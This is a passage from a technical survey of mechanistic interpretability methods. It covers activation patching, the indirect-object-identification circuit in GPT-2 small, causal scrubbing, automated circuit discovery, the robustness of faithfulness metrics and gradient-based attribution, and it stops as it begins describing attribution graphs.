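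Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch produced this output by using the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. It left the third unit unchanged, even though the result makes the patch appear to have found where the network stores its input.

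Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They trained a direction in the MLP activations of layer 8 so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had changed places. It reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7 per cent. But that layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the entire layer slightly *increased* the model's preference for the right name. A direction in the residual stream passed comparable tests, with a reduction of 140.7 per cent before the removal and 127.5 per cent after it. (Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

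This may also explain the editing result. In several layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits with interventions on single directions. These interventions stopped working once they removed the parts of the directions that the output matrix ignores. An edit may therefore succeed by creating a new pathway in a layer that did not store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They note that even the toy network's third unit fails the removal test. Patching the whole unit gives 5, but removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives only 1.8. A direction can accurately describe how the network works and still overlap with dimensions that later weights ignore.

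This criticism depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such vectors to length 1, and in the toy network the rescaled patch gives exactly 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5, because it reduces to the same vector after removal and rescaling. The toy network illustrates the problem well, but the test cannot identify the faithful direction in it, with or without rescaling.

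Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch made the model output the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They prefer to judge proposed algorithms by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also uses this measure for algorithms that match a network only approximately. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of around 85 per cent in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half the logit difference, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer.

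The reply makes a convincing case that overlap with ignored dimensions doesn't prove a direction misleading. But Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so an effective patch doesn't by itself show that training put a feature there. They recommend patching directions in the residual stream, which all information passed on at a token position must go through. They also recommend checking which components write to and read from that direction.

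### How much freedom the mapping has

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Most interpretability papers use linear maps, such as a projection onto a direction, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm.

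If a layer's activations still distinguish every possible input, a sufficiently flexible map could work like a lookup table, assigning each set of activations whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. The map would then do the computation, so a perfect match would be no evidence that the network performs that computation itself.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how models encode information. Researchers can assume the encoding is linear and allow only linear maps, but a network may encode some information in other ways. If researchers allow nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Makelov and colleagues found misleading patches along single directions and in 100-dimensional linear subspaces, so requiring linearity doesn't fully prevent them.

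Patching an entire head or layer between two prompts doesn't involve fitting a map, so the proof doesn't undermine the measured causal effect. The proof does apply when a researcher then claims that the component holds a particular variable of a particular algorithm.

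## How ablation and patching became circuit discovery

A single patch measures the effect of replacing one activation. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers have to find all the components that contribute to it and work out how they depend on one another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, mostly by patching and ablation. Their circuit became a standard test case for later methods.

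### The task and the corrupted sentences

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A simple algorithm can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that are repeated, and outputting the one that remains. They built their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

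The corrupted sentences use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name is the right answer. To ablate a head at some position, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. This average keeps what is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes what varies, such as which name. An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, because every one of them repeats a name.

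### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct effect of one component on another. To measure how a head $h$ affects a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on an original sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with $h$ set to its value from the three-name sentence and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiver computes.
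3. Run the original sentence once more, set only the receiver to the recorded value, let the later layers recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Suppose $h$ outputs 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the other. A middle head outputs $3h$, and the receiver adds $2h$ to that, so its value on the original sentence is 5. Ordinary patching sets $h$ to 0, which lowers the receiver's value to 0. Path patching holds the middle head's output at 3, so the receiver's value falls only from 5 to 3, and the direct effect of $h$ is 2.

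The second step recomputes the MLP layers, so a "direct" path from one head to another may pass through several of them.

### From the output back to the names

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads that strongly pushed the output towards the right name and two that pushed it away. The first three, called name movers, are the name-copying heads from Zhang and Nanda's experiments. Wang and colleagues then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four earlier heads that influence where the name movers attend. Patching the paths into the values of those four led them to the heads that detect the repeated name.

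The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, the examples refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", and send a similar signal |
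| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the right name mainly when the ordinary name movers are ablated |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, which here is John. These heads pass on two clues, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. To compare the clues, Wang and colleagues patched the four heads with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentence had random names in the same arrangement, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the original names but swapped the first two, the logit difference fell to −0.99, which means the model now preferred "John". Position therefore matters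 more than identity. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried reasonably well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position clue and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name clue.

### Where the weights still came in

Wang and colleagues used the OV weights to check that name movers copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, then multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the name was in the top five 98 per cent of the time for the negative name movers and 12 per cent for an average head.

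This check simulates what a head would write if it attended fully to a given name, so the result doesn't depend on where the head attends in the test sentences. The check still starts from vectors produced by running the model.

Wang and colleagues proposed two further weight analyses. One would test whether the QK weights of duplicate-token heads match identical tokens, and the other would repeat Elhage and colleagues' weight analysis of induction heads. They left both out for lack of time, not because they had tried and failed.

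GPT-2 small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any one MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The circuit doesn't explain what those later layers contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside a circuit $C$ is ablated, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model. A faithful circuit has $F(C)$ close to $F(M)$. For the 26-head circuit, the two differed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

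A faithful circuit can still be missing half of the mechanism. If a model has two parallel routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them will look perfect. Completeness tests for this by removing the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model. The incompleteness score is

$$\lvert F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\rvert,$$

and it should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit. In the two-route example, removing the known route destroys the circuit but leaves the model working, so the score is large.

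Minimality guards against padding. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ whose removal leaves $v$ with a noticeable effect:

$$\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\rvert.$$

All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, and some accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

The completeness results were mixed. The circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues first removed random sets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness scores stayed small. They then searched for damaging sets one head at a time and found scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour itself. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The missing parts probably include more backup heads, since *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the incompleteness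 of an IOI circuit from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding such heads.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it did worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler circuit, even though it leaves out more of what the model does.

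The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of cases where the model rated the wrong name more likely than the right one rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. An extra sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent. They conceded that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The circuit also did not fully explain the failure, because the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern that never arises in the original sentences.

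### What "circuit" came to mean

Wang and colleagues pointed out that their definition of a circuit was coarser than the one Olah and colleagues gave in 2020. The IOI circuit consists of whole heads, and an edge between two heads means that replacing what passes along it changes the logit difference. This shows that the first head matters to the second, but not which of its features matter or how the weights use them.

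The newer kind of circuit is also specific to a task. The 26 heads are the ones that help choose between two names, given that a name comes next. A head's role can also change with the task. In this one, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Olah's worry about explanations that hold only on a narrow distribution applies directly to a circuit found with 15 templates.

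Ablation and patching gave researchers an account of a natural behaviour from input to output in a model with MLP layers, which reading the weights had not produced.

### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues tested which heads matter, but much of their explanation concerns what the heads represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, describes how to test both kinds of claim together. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The procedure then replaces activations in every way that should not hurt the model's performance if the hypothesis is true.

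Suppose a network takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's activation can't come from that input, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

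The full procedure works backwards from the output to the inputs. For each part of the model, it picks a random input that matches the current one on whatever that part is supposed to represent, then repeats this for the parts that feed into it. If the model performs much worse after these swaps, some activation carried information that the hypothesis left out.

Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because resampling better matches the hypothesis being tested. Calling a component unimportant means that it carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the model could do without the component's usual range of values. Replacing the component's activation with one from a random input breaks the connection to the current input but preserves that range, while using a zero or an average also removes the normal variation.

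Passing causal scrubbing doesn't prove a hypothesis. The method checks whether inputs the hypothesis implies are equivalent can be swapped for one another, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this can't rule out every wrong hypothesis. A vague hypothesis also passes easily. If every part of the model is supposed to depend on every detail of the input, no swaps are allowed, so the test can't fail. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it handles each path through the model separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

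### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided such projects into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric to measure it. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers. Finally, they patch repeatedly to discard everything the behaviour doesn't depend on. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

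ACDC starts with the whole model as a graph $G$ and a working copy $H$. It visits the components from the output back to the input and tries to remove each incoming edge $e$ in turn, by replacing what passes along that edge with its value on a corrupted prompt. It removes the edge permanently if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from the full model's. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. In effect, ACDC runs a limited form of causal scrubbing, in which each edge either matters completely or not at all.

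One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the IOI task, it took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor and kept nine heads, all among the 26. That run used 50 sentences from a single template and didn't separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

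The nine heads did not include the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative heads, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. ACDC also finds only one of the two inputs in an OR arrangement. It removes the first input it tries because the second still works, and then keeps the second.

ACDC's results depended heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the edges of the hand-made IOI circuit from all other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. With KL divergence, replacing activations with zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts lowered the score to 0.54. But on two tiny transformers with known programs, zeros worked perfectly and corrupted prompts did badly.

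The hand-made circuits are not a secure standard either. One of them completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model. Its discoverers had proposed edges between its heads but had no software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues ran the 37 proposed edges alone, the mean logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so the circuit favoured wrong answers. ACDC found a 98-edge circuit that scored 0.32. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits and found that two could lose 20 per cent of their edges with little effect, suggesting that those two included unnecessary edges.

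### Scores that change with the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined the 87 per cent score more closely. They listed six choices that any such test involves, including what to ablate, what value to replace it with and at which token positions. The seven earlier studies they compared each made a different combination of these choices.

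Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. A score above 100 means the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the whole model's does. Scores fell when they replaced activations with values from individual corrupted sentences instead of averages, and also when they ignored token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

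The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75 and 500, which average to 288. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores, with a few sentences reaching tens of thousands of per cent. The middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. An average of 87 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the circuit closely matches the model on a typical sentence.

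Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps to define the task, not that circuits are meaningless. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in another input's activation therefore leaves that information intact, and the edge looks unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero destroys the information and makes the edge look essential. Once they matched the definition of the correct circuit to the ablation, ACDC and two other search methods all recovered it perfectly. Similarly, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted.

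This explains part of the variation well. It doesn't explain the effect of the order of averaging, or why scores rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, because neither choice corresponds to a different question about the model.

The same problem appears in later studies. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would be a perfect match, and another with 0.07. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes twelve circuits found with one method across several model families. All twelve recovered at least 91 per cent of the behaviour in a patching test, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

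### Many explanations for one network

More than one circuit can pass the same test perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit as a separate network, without the neurons and connections outside it, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

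They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, takes the value 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if any value above 0 counts as true, and AND if only 2 does. An interpretation is valid if the gates fit together through the whole circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, as researchers do when they test for causal abstraction. They started with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects each algorithm predicts. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

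As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers but didn't bring them close to one. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

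These counts overstate the number of distinct explanations. A circuit with one superfluous neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. The circuits also only had to match the network's final answers, on a task with four basic inputs. Even so, two different algorithms perfectly passed a causal test in the same network, which is the central finding.

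One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues had defended their patching method on similar grounds. Another reply is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, but researchers could require an explanation to cover the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out, or to pass several independent kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently from their toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

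All of these explanations describe one network with one set of weights, from which anyone can compute every activation exactly. Knowing the weights would still not settle which explanation is right, because a person has to decide which values count as "true" and which neurons to leave out.

Separately trained networks can also solve the same task with different circuits. Adhikari trained a second small model on the simplified name task, with one head in each of two layers. This model depends on composition, whereas the one-layer model adds the outputs of its two heads. Accuracy collapsed when Adhikari removed the first head's contribution to the second head's queries or values. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 further until it used 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48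 to about 3.50. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to 100 times fewer edges in their sparse models. A large circuit in an ordinary model may therefore reflect how that model happened to spread out its computation more than the task's difficulty.

### Whether a search finds the same circuit twice

Researchers usually compare two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 edges each, 80 of them shared, have an overlap of 80 / 120, or 0.67.

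Some variation is unavoidable. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), any search has to estimate how much each edge matters on individual inputs, combine these estimates over a limited dataset and apply a cutoff. The estimates for individual inputs differed even when the researchers measured causal effects exactly instead of using the usual gradient shortcuts, although exact measurement was feasible only for two tasks in GPT-2 small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method with more consistent results across random samples of 1,000 sentences. But the paper also found that different IOI templates activate distinct circuits, and it recommends searching for each circuit separately. A circuit averaged over 15 templates may therefore not be the circuit for any one of them.

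Reported overlaps vary widely. In *CircuitKIT*, circuits found with different random seeds overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits found on two samples of examples overlapped by 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. These circuits were still about equally useful for steering the model, but the steering method averages over many features, so it is insensitive to which edges the search finds.

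The analyst's choices add further variation. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and records how often each edge appears, which separates the edges into a stable core, those that depend on the settings, and noise. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the ablation, the metric, the prompts and other reasonable choices. Among circuits of the same size, those the searches found had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random ones, so the searches did find real structure.

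It is less clear whether the differing circuits are versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work that followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training and found that individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. But in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the functions of the circuits found under different choices agreed barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. This is evidence against a shared mechanism, at least for the model and tasks in that study.

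A more consistent search would solve only part of the problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that its circuits for image classifiers stay stable under limited changes to the dataset, and its repeated runs on 100 ImageNet classes overlapped by an average of 0.97. But a search that always picked the same one of Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits would have an overlap of 1, even though the other 84 fit the network's behaviour just as well.

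## Gradient attribution and attribution graphs

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or edge, on every pair of prompts. ACDC could search GPT-2 small in minutes or hours because that model has only about 32,000 edges between its heads and MLP layers. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion neurons to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). At a thousand runs per second, patching them all would take a month for one pair of prompts.

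Researchers therefore estimate the effects of most patches from gradients. These estimates made it practical to search millions of learned features as well as a few hundred attention heads. They also led to attribution graphs, which again use the weights as evidence, but only for one prompt at a time.

### Estimating every patch at once

Let $M$ be a metric such as the logit difference, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the values of one activation on the clean and corrupted prompts. The exact effect of putting $a'$ into the clean run is $M(a') - M(a)$, which requires a new run. If the change is small, a straight line approximates the effect:

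$$M(a') - M(a) \;\approx\; (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a}.$$

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of patching an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient from the clean run. If an activation drops from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.

The method is fast because all the estimates use the same three passes through the model. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives every $a$ and $a'$. A backward pass through the clean run gives every gradient, because backpropagation starts at the output and computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it.

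### Where the straight line fails

The approximation fails when the metric is flat near the clean activation but not further away. Suppose an activation $a$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted prompt. It feeds a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a-2)$, and the metric is 4 times the neuron's output. Patching in the corrupted activation raises the metric from 0 to 4. But the neuron is inactive in the clean run, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0.

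Attention has the same problem when a head puts almost all of its attention on one position. Suppose a head gives one position a score of 10 and another a score of 0, so the first gets 0.99995 of the attention, and the metric is 4 times that share. If a corrupted key lowers the first score to 0, the share falls to 0.5 and the metric falls by 2. At the clean value, however, the share changes by only 0.000045 per unit of score. Multiplying that by the score change of −10 and by 4 gives an estimate of −0.0018, which is more than a thousand times too small.

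Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly with each corrupted query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. In the example above, this gives the correct answer of −2. Correcting all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

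AtP\* also addresses effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the large direct effect. This step helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

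Kramár and colleagues intended the estimates as a filter. A researcher ranks the components by estimated effect and then patches the top ones exactly, which exposes false alarms. Missed components are more serious, so they also patched random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. Across Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other shortcuts they tried, and AtP\* usually improved on it. They tested how well the method ranks components, but not whether its estimates were the right size. They expected it to work less well for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

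### Integrated gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat regions by measuring the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\bigg|_{\,z' + \frac{k}{m}(z-z')}.$$

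Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is a loss. The expression $z' + \frac{k}{m}(z-z')$ interpolates between the token embeddings of the two prompts. Five steps ($m = 5$) were usually enough.

In the ReLU example, suppose the activation moves evenly from 3 to 1 as the blend changes. At the five steps, the activation is 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0, and the gradient is 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 1.6, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an estimate of 3.2. This is much closer to the true effect of 4 than the original estimate of 0, and more steps would bring it closer still.

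The method can also use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. Ordinary attribution patching can't use it because its gradient is zero in the clean run, where the model is compared with itself.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", produced one of the largest differences. Attribution patching without integrated gradients gave completely unfaithful circuits until it kept 1,000 edges, partly because it undervalued the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG ranked highly. But on the name-completion task, exact patching reached faithfulness above 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6 when they used logit difference.

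EAP-IG approximated exact patching better than the simpler method only among roughly the top 50 edges, but these seem to matter most for faithfulness, which may explain its success. Across all edges, its total error was not consistently lower, and the simpler method's ranking was closer to that of exact patching.

### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare such methods under fixed conditions. It covers name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking.

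If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(k)\rvert\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly circuits favour the right answer, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the whole model's, and 0 is best.

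| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it scored only 0.28 at separating the circuit's edges from the others, where 0.5 is chance, while variants of attribution patching scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples to save time. More fundamentally, they note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.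 Measuring each edge exactly therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entries improved on these results. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR on the GPT-2 name task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

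*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked components, and pushes the rest towards their values on the corrupted prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. The method is closely related to the earlier ones, since a single training step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. It ranked first on the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

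That lead is less impressive as evidence about how models work. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits moved the logit difference more than five times as far from its corrupted value as the whole model did. The method is evidently very good at finding components that help the right answer, but its circuits exaggerate the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because it has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. They propose a measure that rewards small circuits for choosing the right answer, and on it their standard method only sometimes beat integrated gradients.

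### From components to features

A ranking of heads and MLP layers still leaves a researcher to work out what each one does. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the same gradient methods to features from sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, so that each activation vector became

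$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Both the features and the error terms became nodes in the circuit. Exact patching would be slow with so many nodes, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients.

On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison is biased towards the features, because a single error node can carry information in hundreds of dimensions that nobody has interpreted. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

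One circuit handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not "managers". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause and carry that information past it. This account is easy to follow, but the 86 nodes that people labelled had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves out most of the behaviour.

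Marks and colleagues also used features to repair a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then looked through its circuit and removed features that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, its accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent. The labels were good enough to guide a useful change, even though the circuits were incomplete.

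*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) returns from autoencoder features to ordinary neurons and replaces integrated gradients with a modified form of backpropagation. It also tests this method on the benchmark.

### Building an attribution graph

Edges between autoencoder features still have to pass through the MLP neurons, so their strength depends on which neurons happen to be active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

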